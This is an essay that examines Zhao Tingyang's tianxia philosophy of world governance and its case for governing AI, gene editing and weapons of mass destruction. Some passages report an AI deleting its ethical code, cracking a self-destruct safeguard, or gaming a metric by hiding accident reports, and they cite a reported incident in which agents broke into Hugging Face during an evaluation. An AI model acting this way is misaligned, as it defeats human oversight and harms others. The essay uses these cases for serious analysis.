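# Tianxia Arguments for a World Institution to Govern AI and Other Existential Technologies

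## What is tianxia theory?

Tianxia (天下, usually translated as "all under heaven") is an ancient Chinese word for the world. Tianxia theory is the modern political philosophy of Zhao Tingyang, a Chinese philosopher who argues that the world should become one political order that includes everyone and belongs to everyone. He wants a world institution, meaning a system of world-level rules and bodies, above the existing states. Zhao first developed the theory mainly as an answer to war and clashes between civilizations, and has since applied it to technologies that could endanger all of humanity, including AI. Hanafi (2024), in *Tianxia System and Smart Democracy*, records Zhao's hope that a new tianxia will solve global problems. Zhao lists technological risks first, before financial trouble, climate change and pandemics.

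Sovereignty is final authority, so a sovereign government has no legal superior on its own territory. A nation-state has sovereignty over a bordered territory in the name of one people, and almost every country today has this form. In *All under Heaven*, a review of Zhao's main book, Zarrow (2025) explains that Zhao would let states keep their sovereignty and add a world sovereignty beside it for matters that affect all humanity. His main concerns include species-level risks, which could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Many writers call these existential risks. A pathogen that might leave no survivors is a species-level risk, but an earthquake that levels a capital city is not, however many people it kills.

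### The word and the Zhou model

The word *tianxia* appears on bronzes from the Zhou dynasty (1046–256 BCE) and in the earliest Chinese classics. Later it could mean the whole world or only what the reigning dynasty ruled, so some translators write "kingdom" or "empire". Rigby, in *Tianxia 天下*, treats it as shorthand for the traditional Chinese vision of world order, which is full of Confucian ideas about hierarchy and morality. Zhao keeps the widest meaning. Because classical Chinese has a separate word for a state, *guo*, he concludes that tianxia never meant just a very large state.

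Zhao's model is the order that the Zhou set up about three thousand years ago. This account of it follows *A Political World Philosophy in terms of All-under-heaven (Tian-xia)* (Zhao 2009). The Zhou, a tribe of fewer than 70,000 people, overthrew the Shang, who numbered over a million, and came to lead about a thousand tribes, some much larger than their own. They could not hold so many by force, so they needed an arrangement that the others would want to keep. The king directly ruled a royal domain about twice the size of a large vassal domain. Around it were many domains whose lords ran their own economies, customs and culture. The royal centre kept the common laws, settled disputes between domains, controlled shared resources such as rivers, and decided whose rule was legitimate. The domains owed it contributions in proportion to what they produced. The king had six army divisions and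 a large domain had three, so he could beat any one lord but only match two large ones together. According to Zhao, the order decayed because the centre was too weak to restrain its most ambitious members, and in 221 BCE the first emperor of Qin replaced it with a centralized state. The historian Zarrow suspects that Zhao makes this past look better than it was.

### Zhao and his books

Zhao is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the national research academy in Beijing. *All Under Heaven* (2025), a largely critical essay in China Books Review, calls him tianxia's "most eminent advocate". He first set out the theory in two English essays, after the French anthropologist Alain Le Pichon pressed him in 2000 to write his ideas down in English. He later translated the essays into Chinese and reworked them into *The Tianxia System: An Introduction to the Philosophy of a World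 Institution* (2005). Zhao (2020) gives this history in the foreword to *Alles unter dem Himmel*, the German edition of his later main book, and admits that he had left out many classical sources because his English wasn't good enough to translate them.

Zhao has changed the terms he uses for tianxia. In *Rethinking Empire from a Chinese Concept 'All-under-Heaven' (Tian-xia,天下)*, Zhao (2006) presented it as the ideal of a perfect empire and called it a utopia. At a 2019 meeting at the Free University of Berlin, recorded in *Berlin debates* (Zhao, Feger and colleagues), he rejected "utopia" in favour of his own coinage "contopia", a shared world that people could build. He also complained there about Westerners who describe China as an empire.

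The main book came out in Chinese in 2016, and Joseph Harroff translated it as *All under Heaven: The Tianxia System for a Possible World Order* (2021). In the interview *Tianxia system for a future world and peace in the future*, Zhao (2024) calls the 2005 book only an introduction and the 2016 one a complete theory. The main addition is what he calls an ontology of coexistence. Ontology is the study of what it is for something to exist, and Zhao argues that people and states exist only alongside others, so the conditions for living together come before anyone's private gains. He therefore redefines politics as the art of turning hostility into hospitality. By this definition, war is a failure of politics, whereas the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz called it a continuation of politics.

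Zhao Tingyang's shorter book, *Redefining a Philosophy for World Governance* (2019), gave English readers their first major account of his thought two years before his main book appeared in English. *"Redefining a Philosophy for World Governance" by Zhao Tingyang*, a review in Asian Review of Books, describes the system in it as a plea for cooperation, "short on details but long on passion". That description fits much of Zhao's writing on the subject.

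### Three senses of tianxia

Zhao finds three meanings in the word *tianxia* and wants a future world order to satisfy all of them. The first is the physical world, the land on which people can live. The second is a shared world of hearts and minds, which exists when people generally accept the order they live under (*minxin*, "the people's hearts"). The third is a political world, a system with room for everybody.

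Zhao uses the three layers as a test, which the present world fails. It has land and people, but no institution responsible for the whole and no general acceptance of one, so he calls it a "non-world". A conqueror who seized every continent would also fail the test. Zhao quotes the ancient philosopher Xunzi, who held that enjoying all under heaven means satisfying people by governing them well, and that land taken from people by force does not count.

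Other Chinese scholars read the word differently. Ren (2022), in *Tianxia*, also finds three meanings, but his are geographical, political and international, and in the traditional order all of them centred on China. Zhao's theory relies heavily on his second sense, about hearts and minds, which reflects a choice about which parts of the tradition to carry forward.

### No outside

"No outside" is the principle that a world order excludes nobody and so has no foreigners or enemies by definition. Zhao's metaphysical argument for it is that heaven covers everything that exists, so "all under heaven" must include everything too. This is thin support for a political system, since heaven would cover rival governments as well as a single one. His more practical argument is that no state can stay safe in a disordered world, just as no family can stay safe in a state that is falling apart, so an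 order that excludes some people leaves a source of trouble at its border.

An old story conveys the attitude he has in mind. A man from the state of Jing loses his bow but doesn't mind, because another man of Jing will find it. Confucius suggests leaving out "Jing" and saying that a man lost a bow and a man will find it. Laozi, the founder of Daoism, suggests leaving out "man" as well.

The "no outside" principle allows people to differ. Zhao calls tianxia a system rather than a community because a community needs common beliefs, while a system needs only compatible ones. He borrows an ancient minister's comparison with soup, which nobody would eat if it were made only of water. The principle is a guide to how members should regard everyone else rather than a description of the present, since some states have not yet joined and have a standing invitation.

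### The three constitutional concepts

Zhao proposes three concepts as the basis of a constitution for the world. The first is internalization of the world, which means bringing all nations into one shared system so that none can push harms onto outsiders. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction a negative externality. For example, if a factory poisons a river that people across the border drink from, the factory's government has little reason to stop it, because the victims neither vote nor pay taxes there. If both populations belonged to one system, that system would bear the harm itself. Zhao compares the result to Noah's Ark. In *Tianxia*, an exchange with the French philosopher Régis Debray, he cites the coronavirus outbreak as proof of how far nations already depend on each other.

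The second concept, relational rationality, is reasoning that puts reducing mutual hostility before maximizing one's own exclusive gain. Zhao contrasts it with individual rationality, in which each party pursues its own interest, and he illustrated the difference in Berlin with figurative arithmetic. He thinks individual rationality can lead to a fair division (1+1=2) but almost never does. It can also lead to mutual ruin (1−1=0) or to one party taking nearly everything (1.8+0.2=2). Relational rationality aims at 1+1=3, because people who trust each other don't have to spend effort guarding against each other and can take up projects that neither could manage alone. His examples come from Chinese villages, where neighbours used to help build each other's houses and bring in each other's harvests without keeping a tally.

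At the same meeting, Walter Pfannkuche, a philosopher at the University of Kassel, doubted that the concept adds anything. He cited the Canadian-American philosopher David Gauthier, who had argued that self-interested people do best if they keep to basic rules of conduct, since nobody cooperates with a known cheat. If so, individual rationality already produces trust. Zhao answered that relational rationality rules out war and leads to mutual aid beyond an even exchange. He seems to claim the benefits of cooperation for relational rationality without showing that Gauthier's self-interested people would fail to get them.

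Those people also want peace and help with the harvest. Zhao's reasoner is still distinctive in giving up exclusive gain when it conflicts with safety from hostility.

Confucian improvement, the third concept, is a change in which one party gains if and only if every other party gains too. The name comes from a saying of Confucius that whoever wishes to establish himself should establish others. Zhao sets it against the standard test in economics, the Pareto improvement, in which someone gains and nobody loses. Take two states, A and B, that start with 10 units of wealth each:

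| Wealth of A and B after the change | Pareto improvement? | Confucian improvement? |
|---|---|---|
| 15 and 10 | Yes | No |
| 13 and 12 | Yes | Yes |
| 30 and 11 | Yes | Yes |
| 25 and 8 | No | No |

The first row shows what Zhao objects to. A gains and B's position doesn't change, yet this passes the Pareto test. Zhao's own test requires B to gain as well. In the 2009 article he goes further and imagines rules under which X gains if Y gains and loses if Y loses. Helping Y is then X's best strategy, even if X isn't generous.

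The change in the third row passes because both states gain, even though A ends up nearly three times as rich as B. Pfannkuche observed that even slavery leaves room for Pareto improvements. A reform that made both master and slave slightly better off would also pass Zhao's stricter test. Luise Müller, of the Technical University of Dresden, asked what counts as an advantage and what baseline it should be measured from. According to Zhao and colleagues, Zhao conceded that Confucian improvement cannot guarantee a fully just society but maintained that it is still better than the alternatives. Confucian improvement is also very demanding, since a rule fails if it benefits every country except one and leaves that one exactly where it was.

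### International politics and world politics

Zhao uses "international politics" to mean bargaining among states, in which each pursues its national interest and the outcome reflects what the strongest can get and the others will put up with. "World politics" means starting from the interests of the world as a whole and then working out what each state should do. In climate talks, for example, a delegation doing international politics tries to find out how little its country can cut its emissions. If the delegations were doing world politics, they would first ask how much warming the planet can bear, then work out each country's cuts from that.

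Zhao credits the underlying idea to Laozi, who advised looking at a family from the viewpoint of a family, a state from the viewpoint of a state, and all under heaven from the viewpoint of all under heaven. Zhao argues that Western political thought starts with the individual and stops at the nation-state, so beyond that it can offer only agreements between nation-states. He traces this limit to the Treaties of Westphalia, the European peace settlement of 1648. The United Nations does not overcome it, in his view, because the UN is a "political market" where governments trade interests.

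Zhao said in Berlin that he had long trusted Immanuel Kant's plan for perpetual peace, which relies on a federation of free states. He came to his current position after reading the American political scientist Samuel Huntington, who expected future conflicts to be between civilizations. Zhao decided that Kant's peace could hold only among countries with similar values, religions and political systems, and that the hard cases were conflicts between countries without these similarities.

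The distinction leaves open who decides what the world's interests are. Zhao himself remarks that any nation can devise a philosophy of the world that suits its own interests, and Debray suspects that tianxia may be one.

### A theory for the future

Zhao insists that his theory is "a political philosophy, not a political strategy", and not a form of diplomacy, which he says he has never studied. The theory concerns the future, because the conditions for a tianxia system do not yet exist. He also insists that he is not writing history. In the foreword to the main book he asks historians for their indulgence, and in Berlin he said that he tells sceptical Western scholars that the Zhou invented the concept of tianxia and he invented the theory.

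Ralph Weber, of the University of Basel, thought this arrangement a little too convenient. He argued that the book leaves unclear whether tianxia is something that existed or something that ought to exist, which lets Zhao claim more or less as his argument requires. Zhao replied that the gap between "is" and "ought" matters for knowledge of nature but closes when people create institutions, because they make real what they think should be. That may be true of founding a new order, but it does not settle whether an old one worked. Zhao sometimes uses the old order as evidence, as when he contrasts the long periods of peace under Chinese dynasties with the United Nations' record on international conflicts in the 2006 article. The historians' objections count against that use of history, but they matter much less when he offers the Zhou only as the source of an idea that must be defended on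 its own merits.

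## Why does Zhao Tingyang see AI as a danger to the whole species?

Zhao thinks AI will endanger all of humanity if it becomes conscious of itself, because it could then rewrite the rules that people gave it. Greater ability alone doesn't worry him much, because he regards a machine without self-consciousness as a tool that people can control, however powerful it becomes.

Zhao made this argument mainly in three works. The earliest is a long 2018 essay on the near-term and long-term risks of AI. Jeffrey Ding, then a graduate student at the University of Oxford, featured a translation of it in his newsletter on Chinese writing about AI. In *The Bostrom of China?*, Ding likened Zhao to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who made superintelligence a widely discussed subject. In March 2020 Zhao contributed a chapter to a Chinese collection on AI by 17 thinkers, which grew out of workshops at the Berggruen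 Institute, a research institution with a centre in China. The chapter's title, as given in the institute's *Intelligence and Wisdom*, is a warning that the infinite advancement of technology may be a dangerous gamble.

Zhao's short book, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence*, followed in 2022. In a review titled *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, Zhou explains that the myth is the arrival of superintelligence and the elegy is for what humanity would lose by it.

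### The near-term worries

Zhao's 2018 essay lists four near-term worries: a paradox about self-driving cars, unemployment, estrangement between people, and AI weapons. According to Ding, Zhao distinguishes the car paradox from the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to divert a runaway trolley to kill one person instead of several. He doesn't think self-driving cars endanger humanity. In his later writing, he groups them with AI doctors and AlphaGo Zero, a program that can beat any human at the board game Go, as machines that outdo people at one job and threaten nobody.

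Zhao worries less about unemployment than about the end of work itself. Earlier technological revolutions destroyed jobs and then created new ones, and he expects AI to do the same. That inference is risky, because a machine better than people at nearly everything could take the new jobs too. Zhao thinks nothing can replace the experience of physical labour. If machines take over work and most everyday contact between people, only entertainment is left, and people who have everything they need may no longer know what their lives are for.

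Estrangement worries Zhao more, because he takes from Confucius the idea that people become human through their relations with each other. Neighbours who look after each other's children, for example, have practical reasons to stay on good terms. If one technical system met everyone's needs, people would no longer need each other, and Zhao expects they would soon lose interest in each other too.

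AI weapons are the only item on the list whose purpose is to do harm. They are also hard to reconcile with Zhao's claim that machines are safe until they become self-conscious, because people can do harm with a weapon that has no mind of its own.

### From a Turing machine to a "super Turing machine"

A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It follows a fixed list of rules one step at a time, yet it can carry out any calculation that an ordinary computer can. Zhao uses the term for AI that cannot go beyond its program, and he thinks this describes all existing AI.

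Such a machine is efficient partly because its world is closed. Go has a fixed board and fixed rules, so a Go program doesn't have to assess whether it is playing the right game. According to Zhao, this closed world also leaves the machine unable to abandon a hopeless task. If someone asks it for the last digit of pi, which doesn't exist, it will go on calculating forever. A person would soon give up. People can also invent new rules when the old ones don't work, and Zhao thinks a Turing machine lacks this kind of creativity.

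He then argues that computers could get better at their tasks without ever becoming self-conscious, just as fish and reptiles have become superbly adapted to their lives without turning into a higher type of being. For support he turns to the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, as long as a mechanical procedure can list the axioms. Gödel's proof made statements about numbers double as statements about the system itself. In Zhao's reading, the system examined itself only because Gödel forced it to. Zhao concludes that a Turing machine won't examine itself either unless scientists build the ability into it.

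If they do, they will have made what Zhao calls a super Turing machine. Zhou describes it as a machine with free will that could change its own programs and society's norms to suit its needs. Language would make this possible. A natural language can describe itself, as when an English dictionary defines English words in English. A machine that invented an equally capable language could use it to reinterpret and rebuild all its programs, including any limits that programmers had written into them. Zhao (2019) writes in *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?* that with such a language, AI "could do anything it would".

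The weakest step is the claim that a computer must become a new type of machine to do this. Programmers have long been able to write software that reads and changes its own code, and a computer running such software is still an ordinary Turing machine. The example of pi doesn't work either. A programmer can tell a program to stop after a minute, and today's chatbots reply that pi has no last digit.

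Zhao expected that AI would eventually answer questions as hard as the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He held that this would be computation rather than thinking, because humans had already thought about such questions.

Zhao also tied language closely to self-awareness before chatbots could hold a fluent conversation. He accepts that a machine able to answer questions as thoughtfully as a person would count as aware. By that test, it is hard to say that current systems are still safely short of awareness.

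### What humanity would lose

Zhao expects a self-conscious machine to put its own interests first. If its makers had installed an ethical code that served humans and restricted it, the machine would regard the code as a kind of virus and delete it. Humanity would then have to live with whatever the machine decided.

Zhao compares creating a superintelligence to the story of creation, in which God gave human beings free will and so gave up control over what they thought and did. This was safe for God because he remained infinitely stronger than they were. Humans who gave free will to a superintelligence would be giving it to something stronger than themselves.

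Zhao also fears outcomes other than extinction. Even if a machine ruler protected people and treated them well, he thinks they would become its dependents, permanently losing authority over their own existence and with it much of what makes human life valuable. That loss is a species-level risk only for those who think humanity's prospects include governing itself. Someone who would happily give up self-rule for an end to disease and war could accept all his predictions and still welcome the machine. Zhao asks why anyone would want to create such a powerful ruler, but he doesn't show that a good one would be worse than the wars and diseases people have now.

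Zhao calls a change on this scale an "ontological event", one that gives human life and thought a new starting point. The idea has spread among Chinese scholars of AI ethics. In *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use it to argue that superintelligence would change the structure of human existence, so regulators shouldn't treat it as just a more hazardous tool. They also share Zhao's view that superintelligence would be a break with earlier AI rather than its next stage.

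Yang and colleagues instead propose ethical contracts between humans and machines, with a mechanism that suspends any conflict and passes it to people to decide. Zhao's reasoning suggests the objection that a machine able to delete its ethics could also break its contract.

### The three safety conditions

The 2018 essay, in Ding's summary, includes three conditions for safety from superintelligence: abundant energy, a built-in self-destruct mechanism, and a tianxia system.

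If energy were abundant, humans and machines would not have to compete for it. Zhao has in mind very efficient solar power or stable nuclear fusion. This would remove one motive for conflict, but his own account of human society suggests that others would remain. He argues that power and status are worth having only because few people have them, and abundant energy would not change that. A superintelligence that wanted power over people would still have a reason to fight for it.

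The self-destruct mechanism, which Zhao calls a Gödelian detonator, would go off if the machine tried to change or delete its own program or remove the mechanism. Because Gödel found unavoidable gaps in formal systems, Zhao hopes that engineers could build a detonator that even a self-reflective machine could not disarm. Gödel's theorem doesn't guarantee this, since it concerns statements that a system cannot prove, and a machine can delete code without proving anything about it. Zhao himself calls the detonator a philosophical fancy and leaves its feasibility for scientists to determine.

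He also sees two ways a working detonator could fail. The machine might find an unforeseen way to crack the detonator, or it might develop something like a mental illness and set out to destroy itself after people had come to depend on it for their survival. In the second case, the safety device would cause the disaster. Another problem is that the detonator is triggered by an attempt at self-modification. A machine could do great damage with its original program intact, or build a second machine without a detonator, and never set it off.

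Zhao concludes that no program can make superintelligence completely safe, and that the only sure protection is to prohibit all-powerful AI that can reflect on itself. The problem is therefore political, because a prohibition protects humanity only if everyone obeys it, just as detonators work only if every developer installs one. A single laboratory that ignored the rule could endanger everyone.

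Zhao doesn't trust ethics to prevent that. He thinks moral criticism can't stop a project once money, technology and political power have combined to support it. He also doesn't trust separate decisions to add up to a sensible result, because a choice that is rational for each person or company can be ruinous for all of them together. Each developer might prefer a world without superintelligence and still want to build it before a rival does. Zhao therefore wants a world constitution and a political system that can enforce it, and he thinks competing states can't provide either.

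Zhou reports Zhao's conclusion in its strongest form, that only a tianxia system can manage the world's technological risks. The argument supports only the weaker claim that a prohibition has to reach every country and that someone has to enforce it. A body with authority over a few technologies might do this without the rest of Zhao's programme, such as the rule that every change must benefit everyone. Most of Zhao's reasons for wanting the whole system concern war and clashes between civilizations and have little to do with AI.

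### Other technologies in the same class

Zhao most often pairs AI with gene editing, but he also groups it with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. He treats 1945 as the dividing line, after which humanity could destroy itself. Earlier technology could do terrible harm, but on the whole it extended people's control over their future.

A single failure of any of these technologies could end humanity or civilization. Zhao judges them by *shengsheng*, a concept from the ancient Chinese classic the *Book of Changes* that roughly means the continued flourishing of life. In his reading, the ancients made tools and institutions to secure a future, so a technology that could destroy the species defeats the purpose of making things. Developing one means gambling with human existence, which he thinks no possible prize can justify. He sees modern finance as a gamble too, since it trades on a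 future that nobody can guarantee, but a financial crash leaves survivors who can rebuild.

Gene editing could ruin humanity without killing anyone directly. Zhao fears that the rich and powerful would be the first to gain longer lives and higher intelligence, and would use these advantages to shut everyone else out. An immortal ruling class would never have to make way for the young. People tolerate large differences in wealth, he argues, but may not tolerate some people becoming a different kind of being, and a majority without hope might prefer to destroy everyone, themselves included. He thinks such wars could end humanity before any superintelligence came to rule it.

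A rule against any technology capable of destroying the species is hard to apply. Nuclear fusion, which Zhao wants for abundant energy, relies on the same physics as the hydrogen bomb. Much of the biology that would help someone design a pathogen also helps others design a vaccine. Zhao admits that people can't predict which risks humanity couldn't survive. Someone would therefore have to decide, on incomplete evidence, which technologies the rule covers.

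### Does the danger begin with self-consciousness?

Zhao considers humans the most dangerous creatures on Earth because self-awareness and free will allow them to conceive of every possible evil. He reasons that a machine could be more dangerous than humans only if it had both. In the 2019 article, he states that the danger will come from AI's self-consciousness "rather than its capacity".

His other examples count against this. Hydrogen bombs and engineered pathogens have no self-consciousness, yet he rightly puts them in the same class as superintelligence. If he answered that people control bombs but would not control a superintelligence, the danger would lie in losing control, and self-consciousness is only one way that might happen.

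Many writers on AI risk leave out consciousness. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an older introduction for general readers, defines a superintelligence as a mind much more intelligent than any human. On this view, the main danger is a capable system that pursues the wrong goal. If operators reward an AI system for reducing the number of accidents a factory reports, it could prevent accidents or stop the reports from getting through. The second method might be easier, and the system would need neither malice nor an inner life to choose it. A more capable system would find more of these shortcuts, and people would have more trouble noticing and stopping them.

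Yudkowsky (2006), in *人工智能作为全球风险中的积极和负面因素*, the Chinese translation of an early paper on AI and global risk, argued that AI's builders could cause a disaster because they misunderstand what they have built. Hardly anyone would destroy the world on purpose, so he worried more about someone who presses a button, wrongly confident that they know what it does. In Zhao's account, by contrast, the superintelligence turns against its makers' rules because it has interests of its own.

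In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by wanting to learn how the evaluation was scored. This explanation doesn't depend on whether they were conscious. The break-in was nowhere near a species-level catastrophe, but it is evidence against Zhao's assumption that people can control any machine that lacks self-consciousness. If he replied that the agents must have been self-conscious, it would follow that AI had crossed his threshold without anyone noticing, which would make the threshold useless as a warning.

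A more charitable reading is that Zhao uses "self-consciousness" mainly to mean a system's capacity to reflect on itself and remake its own rules. A machine might do that without any inner experience, and this ability would make it harder to control. On this reading, he has identified one dangerous ability among several, but he still has no grounds for calling machines without it safe.

Some of Zhao's Chinese colleagues disagree with him about where the danger comes from. Yuan's *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?* takes a Marxist approach and argues that both the benefits and the risks of AI come from how people use it, which depends on how society organizes production. Zhao partly agrees, since his fears about AI weapons and a genetically enhanced ruling class concern what people will do to each other with new technology and don't require a self-conscious machine.

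The premise also leads him to the doubtful advice that developers should keep desires, emotions and values out of AI, because he thinks these cause human conflict. He argues that since people disagree about values, a machine that learned one group's values would look down on everyone else. He would prefer an AI without preferences, and he cites the Monkey King of the Chinese novel *Journey to the West*, who remained a threat to heaven until he became a Buddha.

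Zeng Yi, an AI scientist who wrote for the same 2020 collection, draws the opposite conclusion. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he agrees that superintelligence may become self-aware and that the current method of instilling human values through people's feedback will probably not work on it. But he wants it to develop empathy and altruism of its own.

Zeng's proposal is unproven, but Zhao's has a problem in principle. A machine with no preferences would have no reason to do one thing rather than another, so any useful AI system needs a goal. If that goal leaves out human welfare, the system may harm people while pursuing it, however calm it is. Zhao's prediction that a superintelligence would delete its ethical code also assumes that it already wants freedom more than goodness. A machine that cared about people would have a reason to keep the code, because deleting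 it would put them at risk.

Zhao would prohibit AI that can reflect on itself, but a world institution enforcing that ban would have no agreed test for self-consciousness. Its inspectors could, however, test whether a system can break into computers or help someone make a pathogen. If the danger comes from capable systems with the wrong goals, those tests are more useful than looking for self-consciousness, and inspectors would need to start them long before anyone built the machine Zhao fears.

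## Why could competing states not govern such technologies?

Zhao thinks states cannot govern technologies that endanger the whole species, because states compete for exclusive gains and have no authority above them. He is right that the rules must bind everyone who could develop such a technology. But states have sometimes held each other to treaties on dangerous technologies without a sovereign above them, so the need for universal rules doesn't show that the world needs one.

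### The argument in five steps

Zhao makes the argument in pieces, across several works. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Some technologies can harm everyone, whoever develops them. At the 2019 Berlin meeting that Zhao and colleagues recorded, he said that "no world-level or global problem" can be solved locally. His examples included nuclear weapons, AI and genetic engineering.
2. Controlling them takes rules that bind every developer. Zhao told the same meeting that new technology calls for "a world system of the same scale as the new challenges".
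3. States put exclusive interests first, and one that holds back alone loses ground. In his 2009 article, Zhao describes relations between states as "strategies aimed at maximizing national interests".
4. Bodies made up of states, the UN included, have no power above them. The 2009 article states this directly: "such organizations are not above nation-states".
5. So only an authority above the states can do it. In Zhao's words, "a world organization without a world institution is an illusion".

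The first two steps are hard to dispute, although "every developer" covers fewer countries than "all under heaven". A rule about hydrogen bombs has to bind the states that could build one, and most couldn't. Zhao wants the whole world to make the rules, as much for the sake of fairness as for safety. Zarrow reports that Zhao objects to any "one state, or faction" setting the rules for everyone else.

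### Does a state lose by holding back?

Zhao doesn't spell out why a state loses out by holding back, but he refers several times to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, which is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. Suppose that states A and B each decide whether to build a dangerous technology. The table gives A's score for each outcome (higher is better). In one version, the winner of the race gains a real advantage. In the other, even the winner would have been better off without the technology.

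| What the states do | A's score if winning is an advantage | A's score if even the winner regrets it |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| A builds, B holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both build | 2 | 2 |
| A holds back, B builds | 1 | 1 |

When winning is an advantage, the states face a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by building whether or not B builds, and B reasons the same way. Both therefore build and score 2 each, although each would have scored 3 if both had held back. When even the winner regrets building, A builds only if it expects B to build, so both would hold back if each could be sure that the other would.

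Luise Müller raised the second kind of game in Berlin, using an example from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which any hunter can catch a hare alone, but catching a stag takes the whole group. She asked Zhao whether such cooperation needs a central power to guarantee it. He replied that stable rules grow out of custom or come from a strong authority, and that altruism is too rare to rely on. He left out treaties, which states write deliberately without a higher authority imposing them.

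Zhao's own account of superintelligence fits the right-hand column. If a self-conscious machine would take power from everyone, the state that built it would lose its independence too. A government that believed this would have no reason to cheat and would only need to know that others weren't building one. The problem is governments that expect to control the machine, or suspect that a rival expects to. Good evidence about the danger could change their minds even with no authority above them.

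Another of Zhao's arguments also suggests that states can learn restraint. In *Can This Ancient Chinese Philosophy Save Us from Global Chaos?*, Zhao imagines selfish players who copy whatever strategy is working for the others. No trick gives its inventor an advantage for long, and the players end up "equally smart or equally stupid". A hostile strategy then defeats itself, because everyone is using it on everyone else. Zhao concludes that only strategies that put coexistence first survive being copied by everyone. But if so, selfish players have a selfish reason to adopt them. Walter Pfannkuche made a similar point in Berlin, noting that Zhao's book allows the game to settle into a stable balance even without trust.

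The imitation test may not work for AI, however, because the players need many rounds to learn and a technology that can end the human species may not allow a second round. A player with a large enough lead could also stop the others from copying it. The philosopher Stefan Gosepath, of the Free University of Berlin, told Zhao that if one party could dominate the rest for long enough, domination would be its rational choice. Zhao agreed that this was a danger.

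States don't always lose when they restrict a technology unilaterally. In 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme before any treaty required it. The United States had nuclear weapons, so biological weapons added little to its security. How much a state loses through restraint depends on the technology, but in his third step Zhao treats the loss as always large.

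### "Binding on all" does not mean "sovereign"

The argument is weakest at its last step. A sovereign can impose a rule on someone who never agreed to it and forbid them to leave, but a rule can bind in practice without either power if everyone who could break it expects to do worse by breaking it.

Suppose a state would gain G by cheating unnoticed and lose L if other states caught it, which has probability p. On average, the state benefits from cheating only if (1 − p) × G is greater than p × L. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 30, a 25% chance of detection is enough to cancel the expected gain. With a gain of 300 and the same loss, the chance of detection would have to be about 91%.

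A world sovereign could change these numbers by sending inspectors and punishing violators, but a treaty can also provide for inspectors, and its members can cut off trade with a violator. A cheap substitute for the forbidden technology also helps, because it reduces the gain from cheating.

Zhao's claim about the UN is nearly right. The UN Security Council can legally bind every UN member. In 2004, for example, its Resolution 1540 ordered all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. But each of the five permanent members can veto a decision, so the Council cannot bind any of them against its will. Zhao goes too far when he writes in the 2009 article that the UN "can never lead to any real agreements", because the UN Environment Programme organized the negotiations for one of the most successful treaties ever made.

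### Three treaties without a world sovereign

That treaty is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The ozone layer blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Every UN member state belongs to the protocol, and together they have eliminated about 99% of the production and use of the chemicals it controls. In a 2022 assessment sponsored by the World Meteorological Organization, the UN Environment Programme and others, scientists expected the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level by about 2066.

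A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, the American firm DuPont, supplied about a quarter of them and was well placed to sell substitutes. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would be worth far more to Americans than it cost, even if no other country joined in. Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed not to trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, so staying out meant losing customers and suppliers. Richer members also paid poorer ones to convert their factories. The protocol even has a small amount of authority over states. A two-thirds majority, which must include most of the developing members and most of the others, can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the change binds members that voted against it.

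The known violations of the Montreal Protocol were serious, but the treaty survived them. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) found that emissions of the banned chemical had been rising since about 2012. Air samples from South Korea and Japan pointed to eastern China as a main source. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. Detection had taken about five years, a delay the ozone layer could withstand.

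Nuclear weapons are harder to control by treaty, because they can protect a government from invasion. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, and by the UN's count 191 states have joined. It recognizes five nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), which promise to work towards disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

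In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty explains only part of this, because American military protection also gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build their own weapons. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined the treaty in 1991.

Nuclear inspection is feasible because a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either usually takes large, specialized plants. Even so, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency were regularly visiting its declared sites, and they learned its full extent only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The agency responded with a stronger inspection agreement, but states may choose whether to accept it. Libya also cheated before giving up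 its programme in 2003, as did North Korea. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows members to leave on three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has nearly 190 members but no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped create the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and it was not until 1992 that Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military was responsible.

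Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating an inspection system, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft. It argued that inspectors would miss cheats and expose secrets from companies and American defensive research. The objection has some force, because a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory can use much of the same equipment, and a small team can work in an ordinary building. Most members probably obey the convention anyway, partly because germ weapons are hard to aim and can infect the side that uses them.

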